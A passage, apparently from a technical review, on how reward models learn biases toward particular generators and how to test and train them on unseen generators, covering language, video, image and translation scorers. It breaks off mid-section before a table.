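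Suppose a new generator is better than an established one by 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so people prefer its outputs sigmoid(0.8) = 69% of the time. Its style resembles that of a weak generator in the pool, so the reward model gives it an offset of −1.1 relative to the established one. This kind of inference helped within the pool. Here, even if the reward model otherwise estimates quality perfectly, the predicted difference is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3. The reward model therefore ranks the new generator below the established one, predicting that it will win only sigmoid(−0.3) = 43% of the time.

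An offset of this size is plausible. The win rates of 32% and 79% in Yang and colleagues' data differ by 2.1 in log-odds. However, the generators' opponents varied, and a reward model that scores partly on content would need a smaller offset.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five finished reward models for such sensitivity to style, including the leader on RewardBench 2. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under the median of nine others. An answer can score highly without coming from that language model, so the measure detects resemblance as well as authorship. They repeated this for ten language models and correlated each set of scores with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or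 negative, with particular language models. Squaring these larger correlations suggests that resemblance to one language model is associated with 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers rank.

Fein and colleagues regard this as contamination of the reward. Some of it could be legitimate, since text that a good language model assigns high probability may also be better text. The correlation doesn't separate any legitimate part from the unfair part, so it is better evidence that style and reward are linked than of how large the unfair part is.

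The reward model's base model also contributes to the offset. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked the same set of outputs. Each group ranked outputs from its own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. Differences in output quality can't explain this, because all the reward models scored the same texts. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so cleaning the preference data would probably not remove it entirely.

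### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues give the most detailed account of how identity enters during training. They compared two sets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, the first turn of each conversation offers answers from several of 21 models, and later turns offer two answers from the model the user chose. In Community Alignment, all four answers at every turn come from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and are sampled to vary in content. The researchers used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment.

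They wanted to know which pairs a reward model can predict only after training on them. For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets, dividing the data by user so that nobody's preferences appeared in both training and test data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five. Its memorisation score is

(average probability given to the right answer when the pair was in the training data) − (the same average when it was not).

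A high score means the reward model had to learn the pair individually. A low score can mean either that the model predicts the pair well without having seen it or that it fails whether or not it has seen the pair, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

They then described each pair by the differences between its two answers, using 84 automatically measured features together with the datasets' own records of users and models. A small neural network learned to predict the three quantities from these differences. Finally, they used Shapley values, a method of dividing a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to estimate how much each group of features mattered. For PRISM, the strongest groups were:

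| Difference between the two answers | Influence when the pair was in training | Influence when it was held out | Influence on memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Model identity ranks first in every column. Its influence is nearly as large on held-out pairs as on training pairs, as expected of a generator offset, because the preference for certain models carries over to new users and new conversations. The reward models' ranking of the 21 models also agreed closely with the users' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, so the offset was right on average.

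The reward models did worse when a user rejected an answer from a usually preferred model, moderately so if the pair had been in training and much more so if it had not. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learn to link each model's style to user preference and then memorise the exceptions. Performance also fell when both answers came from the same model, especially on training pairs. Same-model pairs come from later turns in the conversation, however, and their answers are likely to be more alike, so the lack of a difference in model style may not be the only reason for the drop.

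In both datasets, the reward models fitted training pairs particularly well when the margin, meaning the strength of the user's preference, was large. In PRISM, though, the margin made little difference on held-out pairs except at the extremes. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for clear cases and memorize close ones. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages the opposite, because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even when the order is already right. For PRISM, the researchers had added the users' margins to the loss, which could have produced the effect. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where they had no such ratings and estimated margins from different users' choices on the same prompt.

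Community Alignment has no differences between generators that a reward model could use as a shortcut, but the reward models did markedly worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in this group's English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models seem to have memorised something about how the dataset was assembled, so removing one shortcut does not ensure that they will learn no others.

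The evidence comes from reward models with only 1 billion parameters. A smaller version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave strongly correlated results and the same main determinants for PRISM, but leading reward models are larger still. Training ran for three passes through the data although accuracy peaked after one, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, so these models probably memorised more than well-tuned ones would. However, the researchers updated only about 2% as many parameters as the model contains, which usually causes less memorisation than full training. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

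The Shapley values describe the small network that predicted memorisation, so they show associations and not what happens inside the reward model. Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in PRISM's memorisation scores. All the held-out pairs came from the same 21 models, so the study doesn't test unseen generators. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole models in future tests.

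### Changing which outputs meet

The simplest way to keep the offset out of the training signal is to train only on pairs of outputs from the same generator. This prevents the pool's win rates from creating an offset, but it doesn't remove one already present in the base model.

Even same-generator pairs can create an offset indirectly. Suppose people usually prefer the longer of two answers from the same generator because it covers more. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. This raises a wordy generator's scores relative to a terse one's across all prompts, whether or not the extra words add anything. Still, the offset comes from a feature of the answers that people responded to, not from a generator's reputation.

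Matching a few visible features of a mixed pair does not seem to work as well as changing the source. *More is Less* (2025) examined DPO safety training with preferred answers from existing datasets and rejected answers from the models themselves. The trained models remained easy to attack. Neither equalising the average length of preferred and rejected answers nor filtering out pairs whose answers differed in relevance solved this. Any remaining difference between the sources could have served as a shortcut. The experiment measured the safety of policies, not the accuracy of a separate reward model, but DPO uses the same kind of loss as reward model training.

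Yang and colleagues recommend keeping cross-generator pairs but balancing the winners, so that each of two generators wins half of their pairs and their names no longer predict the winner. Because of the loss, however, balancing can also bias a scorer against the better generator. Suppose generator A wins 75% of its pairs against B because its outputs are better. Reaching 50% requires discarding two of every three of A's wins, which divides A's odds of winning by three on every kind of prompt. A scorer that already judged quality accurately would fit the remaining data best by giving A an offset of −1.1. Balancing is therefore useful for a test, where it exposes scorers that rely on names, but riskier for training a scorer that will have to rank whole models.

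### Rewriting answers to expose shortcuts

Another approach is to change the style of an answer while keeping its content. Researchers call the result a counterfactual, which shows how the same answer would have looked without, say, its bullet points. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such rewrites to exaggerate one feature at a time, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Across all features, the preference model disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of these comparisons. The paper proposes adding the rewritten pairs to the training data, with the exaggerated version marked as worse.

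Marking a style as worse can make a reward model overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics, giving them an incorrect answer and a correct one that was either concise or verbose. An older reward model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter a preference for length, favoured concise answers and more often chose a concise wrong answer over a verbose right one.

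Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoid giving the rewrites labels of their own. They use them only to find out which training pairs the reward model is currently judging by style. A set of rules strips formatting, verbosity and stock phrases from the chosen answer, and checks that the result stays close to the original. The current reward model scores both versions against the rejected answer. The pair's sensitivity is

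average change in the score gap + μ × share of rewrites that reverse the preference,

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. The pair then gets a weight of 1 − sensitivity in the Bradley-Terry loss, with a minimum of 0.1. If removing the formatting changes the gap by 0.6 without reversing the preference, for instance, the pair counts for only 0.4 of a normal one.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same human preference data with and without these weights. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style is often misleading, the weights raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains on RewardBench 2 were smaller, from 63.5 to 66.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 67.9 to 68.0 for the other.

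When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on the hard part, below the 41.3% from ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts, so how it scores the rewrites can't be used to predict which pairs will cause trouble later. Updating the weights more often gave steadily better results.

The method probes only the chosen answer, and simple rules may miss subtler marks of authorship. A direct test for generator offsets would rewrite one generator's answer in another's style and check whether the score changes. DynaCF's rewrites remove general features such as formatting, so they may reduce the offset, but its experiments do not measure this effect.

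### Penalising shortcuts in the loss

Developers can also write the penalty directly into training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features at once. (They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the dataset.) Their loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K measures how similar the two answers are in length, tone and the other listed features, and is largest when they match. Subtracting K means that matched pairs need a wider gap to reach the same loss, so training puts slightly more emphasis on pairs where these features can't serve as shortcuts. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature within a training batch.

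The first term is probably the weaker of the two. Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, and when a pair's scores are equal, a shift of 0.1 increases the gradient on the scores by only 5%.

With Llama 3 8B as the base model, their method scored 87.8 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training and 87.0 for the best competing remedy. On RM-Bench, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.0 and the best other reward model they listed averaged 70.1, though the models were trained on different data. On the hard part of RM-Bench, their model scored 46.9, while one competitor scored 53.0. The reward score's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) fell nearly to zero.

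Zero correlation is not always the right target. If better answers are somewhat longer, a perfect reward model's scores will correlate with length. The features that Ye and colleagues extracted included a language model's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, and these qualities are often part of what makes an answer good.

The same difficulty arises when the penalty targets the generator itself. Yang and colleagues built a scorer much like the equation at the start of this section, with separate parts for content, length and generator, all given the same text. They penalised any correlation between the content part and either length or the generator's win rate, then scored with the content part alone. This stopped the scorer from favouring the generator that usually won, but its result on all pairs fell from 61.3 to 50.5, which is no better than chance. In a version that also received the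 video and sound, the result fell to 46.2 and the scorer became biased against the usual winner.

The result may mean that the original scorer had learned almost nothing except length and identity. But a generator with a high win rate may write better descriptions, in which case forcing the content part to be unrelated to win rates would remove real information about quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that generator identity and quality are closely linked in this dataset, and that what remains after a penalty isn't necessarily quality.

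In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) go further by trying to remove information about an output's source from the reward model's internal representation. They start with labelled outputs from one domain and unlabelled outputs from another. A second part of the network, the critic, learns to identify an output's domain from this representation, while the main network learns to produce representations that prevent the critic from doing so. At the same time, the ordinary preference loss trains the model to distinguish good outputs from bad ones in the labelled domain.

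Training a network to make the old and new data look alike raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring from tidy text to noisy internet posts. The experiments did not test transfer between generators. The approach would suit a new generator in one respect, because it needs only unlabelled outputs, which are easy to collect. However, a new generator is often better than the old ones, and making their outputs look alike to the network could hide part of that improvement.

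### The form of the reward model

A reward model's architecture also affects how much it depends on exact wording. The usual kind, an explicit reward model, computes its score from the network's final internal state. A policy trained with DPO can also serve as an implicit reward model, with a score based on its own output probabilities. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on UltraFeedback from the same six language models, with the same loss.

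The explicit reward models were usually more accurate on new examples from UltraFeedback and on versions with paraphrased or translated answers. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better. This is because training changes the two kinds of score differently. Raising an implicit score means raising the probability of particular tokens, or word fragments, which may not help another answer that makes the same point in different words and can even lower its score. An explicit score changes mainly through the model's internal representation, where answers with similar meanings tend to be close together.

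Razin and colleagues also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to check proposed Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model could not produce a single correct route, but it was 99.3% accurate at checking them, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

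A new generator often words familiar content differently, so these results favour explicit reward models for scoring unseen generators. But paraphrases only approximate a new generator's outputs, which may also contain different kinds of mistakes.

A third design, the generative reward model, takes two answers together and outputs which one is better. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, found that an explicit reward model did better on test data similar to its training data, while a generative one did better on RewardBench, which differed from the training data. To improve the generative design, they first trained the model to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without preference labels, and then trained it on preference labels with label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, the resulting model beat an ordinary explicit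 reward model by 11.0 points on RewardBench and an ordinary generative one by 5.1.

Label smoothing has a useful connection to the large-margin problem. If z is the gap in favour of the chosen answer and ε is the assumed uncertainty, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(z) + εz.

The loss is lowest where sigmoid(z) = 1 − ε, which is a gap of about 2.2 at Wang and colleagues' setting of ε = 0.1. Widening the gap further raises the loss. In principle, this limits the incentive that Verhoeven and colleagues identified, including the incentive to inflate offsets on pairs that a strong generator wins easily. Wang and colleagues did not test the loss for that purpose.

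### POLAR: learning to tell generators apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a method that deliberately trains a reward model to recognise differences between generators, then uses that ability to compare an output with a reference answer.

The first stage needs no preference labels. For each prompt, one generator from a large and varied pool produces two outputs, A1 and A2, and a different generator produces B1. The network takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate, and training minimises

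−log sigmoid(r(x, A1, A2) − r(x, A1, B1)).

With A1 as the reference, the network learns to score another output from the same generator above an output from a different one. At this stage it does not learn which outputs are good or bad. Outputs are easy to sample, so the training set can be very large. The loss fell predictably as the researchers made the network bigger. The curve they fitted to models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters implies about a 9% lower loss for each tenfold increase in size.

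In the second stage, people rank three outputs from one generator for the same prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three come from the same generator, recognising the generator is no longer enough. The network must use the finer distinctions it learned earlier to measure how far each output falls short of the reference.

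Dou and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell the second-best answer from the third-best when the best served as the reference. On science and engineering questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the strongest conventional reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The researchers tested the conventional models both with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result, but those models had not been trained with references.

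PPO with POLAR as the reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while PPO with a conventional reward model ten times POLAR's size raised it to 49.6. For Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, POLAR raised the average from 64.5 to 70.5, and the larger reward model raised it to 67.2.

Some of this advantage comes from the reference answers and the second-stage data, and not from telling generators apart. The researchers separated these contributions with InternLM3 8B Instruct as the policy:

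| Reward model used to train the policy | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Conventional, same human rankings | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With a reference answer, no first stage | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The first stage accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained by the 7-billion-parameter model and about half of the smaller model's gain. It helps, but less than the headline comparisons suggest. Versions without the first stage were already competitive in the preference test, so the large accuracy gaps there probably come more from the references and the human rankings. Fine-tuning the policy on the same reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the reward model added something that the references alone did not.

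POLAR's success suggests that information about which generator wrote an output is useful if training ties it to a target rather than to how often that generator won. A conventional reward model that gives generator A an offset of 1.1 applies it to every prompt, whereas POLAR's score depends on the reference, so a different reference can favour a different generator.

POLAR needs a good reference answer for every prompt, from a person or a strong model. This is manageable in training, where developers can prepare the prompts in advance, but harder in open-ended use. Relying on references also brings back a bias towards some generators if the reward model has to rank whole generators. When all the references come from one strong model, a generator descended from that model may score higher simply because it sounds similar. Dou and colleagues did not test this, since they judged the trained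 policies on separate benchmarks and not by POLAR's scores.

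## Testing the reward model on generators it has not seen

A random split of preference data puts the same generators in the training set and the test set, so it can't show how a reward model will handle a new generator. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole generators instead. The tester sets aside every pair that includes an output from the chosen generator, trains the reward model on the remaining pairs, and tests it on the ones set aside.

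### What to hold out

Holding out a single generator is the least demanding version of the test because closely related models usually stay in the pool. If a pool contains three sizes of one company's model, removing the middle one leaves two others with much the same style. Holding out the whole family removes all three and takes fewer training runs. With 30 generators from 12 families, as in the pool Melikidze and colleagues used, holding out each generator in turn takes 30 runs, while holding out each family takes 12. The reward model's base model should also come from outside the held-out family, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour outputs from models related to their base model.

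Holding out every generator released after a certain date is the test closest to real use. New generators tend to be both different from old ones and better, and either change can make a reward model less accurate. This test needs only one training run, but it gives a result for only one date. The base model should also predate the cut-off, since recent web text contains a lot of recent AI output.

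The test prompts should always be new. Several generators usually answer each prompt in a pool, and a reward model that trained on four answers to a question will find a fifth easier to judge. The tester should therefore split the prompts into training and test sets before splitting the generators.

A reward model may be less accurate on a held-out generator only because that generator's pairs are harder to judge, for instance because both answers are good. A second reward model, trained on the same number of pairs but with that generator included, helps to check this. Both models score the same test pairs, and any difference in their accuracy comes from not having trained the first model on that generator.

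Testers can't retrain a finished public reward model in this way, but they can test it on generators released after it. Those generators cannot have been in its training data, although older related models may have been.

### What to measure

Evaluators should report accuracy separately for same-generator and cross-generator pairs. Same-generator accuracy matters for best-of-N, while cross-generator accuracy matters for ranking models and labelling mixed pairs. The most useful cross-generator pairs compare the held-out generator with a familiar one, because scoring one generator's outputs unfairly high or low would do the most harm there.

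Accuracy on pairs also overstates how often a reward model will find the best of several outputs. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, collected four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 questions and wrote a prompt to suit each answer. The reward model with the highest accuracy on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly but gave the right answer the top score only 49.2% of the time. That figure would be 34% if the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, so the model's errors seem to cluster on particular prompts. The benchmark tests changes in what the user wants, not new generators, but the same gap would affect best-of-N with any generator.

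For whole models, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the order by average score and the order by human judgement:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. With few generators it is a coarse measure. If a test has four and the reward model swaps two neighbours, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.8, with no possible value in between.

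The signed error shows which generators benefit. For generator g, it is

(share of comparisons that g wins by the reward model's scores) − (share that g wins by human judgement).

A positive error means that the reward model overrates g. An undeserved win for one generator counts as a loss for its opponent, so a reward model that overrates some generators in a closed set must underrate others. The error is therefore relative to the opponents in the test.

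### A baseline that uses only names

These figures need to be compared with those of a predictor given only the generators' names, not the videos. *IsoVRBench*, a University of Washington and Meta study of video reward models (October 2026), built such a predictor for three existing benchmarks. It divided each benchmark's human judgements into five parts. For each pair in one part, the predictor chose the generator that had won more often against the other in the remaining four parts.

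| Benchmark | Generators | Names only | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

The figures are the percentage of human preferences predicted correctly. VideoReward, a reward model with 2 billion parameters trained on human preferences, is less accurate on all three benchmarks than predictions based only on the generators' names. The best reward model is clearly more accurate than those predictions only on GenAI-Bench. Names are so informative because the generators differ greatly in quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the weakest won 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest won 80.9%.

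The baseline has an advantage over a reward model because it uses human judgements of the generators in the test. A names-only predictor fitted to the training pool could only guess about a held-out generator. It makes sense to report both. If the baseline scores 78% and the predictor fitted to the training pool scores 50%, a reward model that scores 66% has learned something that carries over to new generators, but its accuracy doesn't show that it can tell when a usually weaker generator has produced the better output. Yang and colleagues' separate figure for pairs in which the usually weaker generator won tests this directly.

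A benchmark gives a misleading ranking of reward models when the generators' names largely predict which videos it marks as preferred. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as a simple test of how often each one prefers a large generator's video to a smaller generator's.

### Why the number of generators sets the limit

Preference benchmarks often contain thousands of pairs from only a few generators. Adding more pairs from the same generators helps measure the reward model's error on them more precisely, but doesn't show how much the error would vary on other generators.

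Suppose that signed errors vary between generators with a standard deviation of τ, and that a test holds out G unrelated generators with m comparisons each. The standard error of the average signed error is then roughly

√((τ² + v/m) / G),

where v is the variance from one comparison to the next. Take τ as 10 percentage points and v as 0.3, which is about right if the reward model and the human judges disagree on 30% of pairs. Two held-out generators with 1,000 comparisons each give a standard error of 7.2 points. Collecting 10,000 comparisons for each reduces it only to 7.1. Spreading the original 2,000 comparisons over 20 generators reduces it to 2.5. The formula assumes that the generators are unrelated, so 20 models from two families may be worth little more than two.

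The same limit applies to tests of whether training on a generator leads a reward model to favour it. Suppose half the generators in a test were in the training data, and the reward model rates each of them more generously than any of the others. With four generators, this pattern would occur by chance in one test in six, however many pairs each test contained. The probability falls to one in 20 with six generators and one in 70 with eight.

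### Video generators inside and outside the training data

VBench-2.0 has only four generators, two of which VideoReward had trained on. *IsoVRBench* compared the win rates implied by VideoReward's scores with the human ones, and did the same for IsoVRM-VR, a version of VideoReward with further training on edited videos:

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Human win rate | VideoReward's error | IsoVRM-VR's error |
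|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | yes, in other versions | 64.6 | +6.3 | +16.6 |
| Sora | no | 61.9 | −14.0 | +8.3 |
| HunyuanVideo | no | 47.6 | −6.5 | −4.7 |
| CogVideo | yes | 28.1 | +12.8 | −18.4 |

VideoReward overrates the two generators from its training data and underrates the other two. The clearest example is CogVideo, which won 44.8% of its comparisons in the training data. On VBench-2.0, VideoReward's scores gave it a win rate of 40.9%, but people preferred it only 28.1% of the time. We would expect this if VideoReward had learned a generator offset for CogVideo and applied it against stronger opponents.

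The study puts the probability of the pattern arising by chance at one in eight. That matches four independent coin flips, where 2 of the 16 outcomes separate the familiar generators from the unfamiliar ones, in one direction or the other. The errors aren't independent, because one generator's gain is another's loss, but the evidence is weak whether the probability is one in six or one in eight.

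Random scoring errors could also explain part of the pattern. A scorer that often guesses moves every win rate towards 50%, which could account for the two largest errors, the rise in CogVideo's win rate and the fall in Sora's. Guessing would not explain the other two errors, because Kling's win rate rose from 64.6% and HunyuanVideo's fell from 47.6%, both away from 50%. The table is a good example of how to look for favouritism, but more generators would be needed to establish it.

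VideoReward's scores put the four generators in the same order as the human judgements, so the rank correlation is 1 and would not have revealed any of this.

### Changing one thing in a video

Most of *IsoVRBench* concerns a way to test and train reward models without comparing different generators. The researchers start from a video made by a strong generator, Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, and produce a second version that is worse in a known respect. The original is always the right answer, so no one has to label the pairs. People checked only 45 pairs of each type, to confirm that the difference was visible. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes:

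| Change to the original | Same generator on both sides | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments in a new order | yes | 60.8 | 100 |
| Frames repeated to make the motion stutter | yes | 71.6 | 93 |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | yes | 84.7 | 100 |
| One detail of the prompt altered | yes | 78.9 | 98 |
| 8 rendering steps instead of 50 | yes | 80.5 | 84 |
| Smaller generator, same first frame | no | 76.3 | 98 |
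| Smaller generator (5 billion parameters) | no | 89.6 | 98 |
| Smallest generator (1.3 billion parameters) | no | 81.6 | 100 |

The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and different reward models lead in different rows. Reward models do worst when the two videos contain the same frames in a different order. Six of the nine scored at or below chance on this test, though ties count as errors. PickScore, which scores individual frames, had the best average (81.3%) on the three changes of generator but scored 45.0% on reordered videos.

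Increasing the number of frames from four to the most each reward model could accept raised average accuracy on reordered videos by only 1.5 points, although VideoReward improved by 16.9. Results on five published benchmarks did not predict performance on reordered videos, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.37. A reward model can evidently separate good generators from bad ones and still fail to detect a fault that every human judge saw.

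The researchers then made 160,000 more pairs with the same eight changes and trained two reward models. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the same base model as VideoReward and used no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward itself. Both identified the better video at least 99% of the time for six of the changes. For reordered videos they reached 84.9% and 89.5%. These test videos used new prompts but the same kinds of change as in training, so tests on human preferences are better evidence of wider improvement:

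| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

VideoReward scores 56.3 on VBench-2.0 here, rather than the 50.6 in the comparison with names, because this test uses 11,029 pairs instead of 2,494. The clearest gains are on VBench-2.0, the benchmark known to include generators that were absent from VideoReward's training data. On the other benchmarks, edited videos improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. The exception is IsoVRM-VR's gain on MJ-Bench-Video, which amounts to about three of that benchmark's 116 pairs.

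Five of the eight changes keep the same generator on both sides of a pair, so those pairs provide no direct training signal for a generator offset. When the researchers left out the other three changes, IsoVRM-Q2 lost 0.5 to 1.9 points, which suggests that the same-generator pairs supplied most of what carried over. They reported this comparison for every benchmark except VBench-2.0, where it would have been most informative.

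IsoVRM-VR's signed errors are larger than VideoReward's on average, 12.0 points compared with 9.9, even though its accuracy is 7.2 points higher. Unlike VideoReward's, however, they don't depend on which generators were in the training data. IsoVRM-VR overrates the two best generators and underrates the two weakest, so it exaggerates differences that people also see. A scorer that consistently prefers the better generator will do this whenever human judges sometimes prefer the weaker one. The exaggeration doesn't affect a ranking, but it would mislead anyone who read the implied win rates as forecasts.

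The edited pairs also helped to train a generator. The researchers trained the same video generator with each of the three reward models, and people compared the results on 80 prompts, three times each. People preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained with VideoReward 56.2% of the time. Repeated judgements of the same comparison agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the preference is mild.

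### The translation precedent

Translation researchers faced the problem of unfamiliar generators earlier, because each year's WMT evaluation brings new systems. In a 2020 experiment on quality drift, Sellam and colleagues tested whether BLEURT could learn from poor translations and still score good ones. They sorted the rated translations from WMT 2017 into ten equal groups, from the worst (B = 1) to the best (B = 10). They kept each translation for training with probability 1/B^α, and for testing with probability 1/(11 − B)^α. At α = 0 the two sets are alike. At α = 3 they kept all of the worst group and about one in a thousand of the best for training, and did the reverse for testing.

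One version of BLEURT was a general language model trained directly on human ratings. With the training data skewed at α = 1, it agreed with people less than BERTscore did, a metric that measures similarity of meaning without training on ratings. From α = 1.5, it also did worse than BLEU. The full BLEURT was first trained to predict several existing similarity measures on 6.5 million artificially damaged or reworded sentences from Wikipedia. It stayed ahead of both BERTscore and BLEU until α = 3.

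Every metric, including those not trained on ratings, did worse as the test translations improved. Good translations are harder to rank, so lower accuracy on better outputs doesn't by itself show that a scorer is out of date.

The skew applied to individual translations, not whole systems, so one system's bad translations could be in the training set and its good ones in the test set. The training set also shrank as the skew grew, from 5,344 translations to about 640 at α = 3, so some of the damage could come from having less data.

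A second experiment did hold out systems, using ratings of nine programs that turn database entries into sentences. The ratings were divided either by program or by input. BLEURT without the Wikipedia stage needed about a third of the data to beat the older metrics on most tasks, and it still trailed them on accuracy of meaning when tested on programs it had not seen in training. After the Wikipedia stage and training on translation ratings, BLEURT roughly matched BERTscore on this task without any task-specific ratings.

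*Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* gives results for a hold-out by date. The researchers trained on ratings from 2015 to 2018 and tested on 2019. These are average correlations with human judgement for translation into English from seven languages:

| Metric | Trained on human ratings | Individual translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | yes | 0.339 | 0.966 |
| Simple BERT scorer | yes | 0.296 | 0.974 |
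| BERTscore | no | 0.330 | 0.966 |
| YiSi-1 | no | 0.326 | 0.971 |

The columns use different kinds of correlation, so figures are comparable only within a column. Training on four years of ratings gave BLEURT a small lead on individual translations and no lead in ranking systems. The simple scorer, a smaller language model fitted directly to the ratings, was the worst of the four at judging individual translations and the best at ranking systems. The differences in the last column are tiny, but this reversal is a good reason to test a pooled reward model on both individual outputs and system rankings.

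An average also hides large errors on particular languages. For translation from Gujarati, BLEURT's system-level correlation was 0.865, compared with 0.981 for BERTscore. The source texts change each year along with the systems, so neither figure isolates the effect of new generators.

### Choosing images from different generators

Even in best-of-N, where the generator offset cancels out, reward models can differ in how well they suit each generator. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (November 2026), Su, Wang and colleagues used several reward models to select images from four generators with quite different designs. They counted how often the selected image met the requirements of GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts ask for specific objects, numbers, colours and positions.

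The paper's own reward model scored highest on three of the generators. Choosing from 50 images, it reached 64.5% on SD-Turbo, where the next best reward model reached 62.4%, and 78.1% on FLUX.1-Schnell, where the next best reached 75.7%. On SANA it reached just over 80% with 40 images, about 4 points ahead of the next best. On Bagel, the strongest generator, it reached about 83%, roughly level with another reward model, HPSv3.

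The ranking of the other reward models changed from one generator to the next, and some that were near the top for one were in the middle for another. Su and colleagues do not explain the changes. Generators probably fail in different ways, so a reward model that is good at counting objects helps most with a generator that often miscounts. A strong generator also leaves less room for any reward model to help. A developer using best-of-N with a new generator should therefore test reward models on that generator's own outputs rather than rely on their ranking for an older one.

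The training method behind the leading reward model is relevant to unseen generators too. Ordinary preference pairs have one prompt and two images, which may differ in style and polish as well as correctness. Su and colleagues added pairs with one image and two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. If the score has a part that depends only on the image, that part cancels:

(image part + match with right prompt) − (image part + match with wrong prompt) = difference in match.

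Both sides of each pair are the same image, so a generator's visual style can't help predict the answer. These pairs made up about 24% of the training data. Adding them left accuracy on human preferences unchanged at 66.3% and raised average accuracy on tests of visual understanding from 78.4% to 85.3%. The rest of the data was ordinary pairs, which could still teach the reward model an offset, but the experiments did not measure this.

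### When the prompts and labels change too

A reward model may be used with new prompts and new standards of judgement as well as new generators. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) tested reward models under all three changes at once. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels supplied by a smaller one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

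They trained a small reward model on half of a preference dataset with its original labels. It then labelled the other half, and a larger model trained on those labels. They tested the larger model on the same dataset and on two others with the same broad aim, such as judging helpfulness. These results are for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Except in the last row, all the training data came from HelpSteer3:

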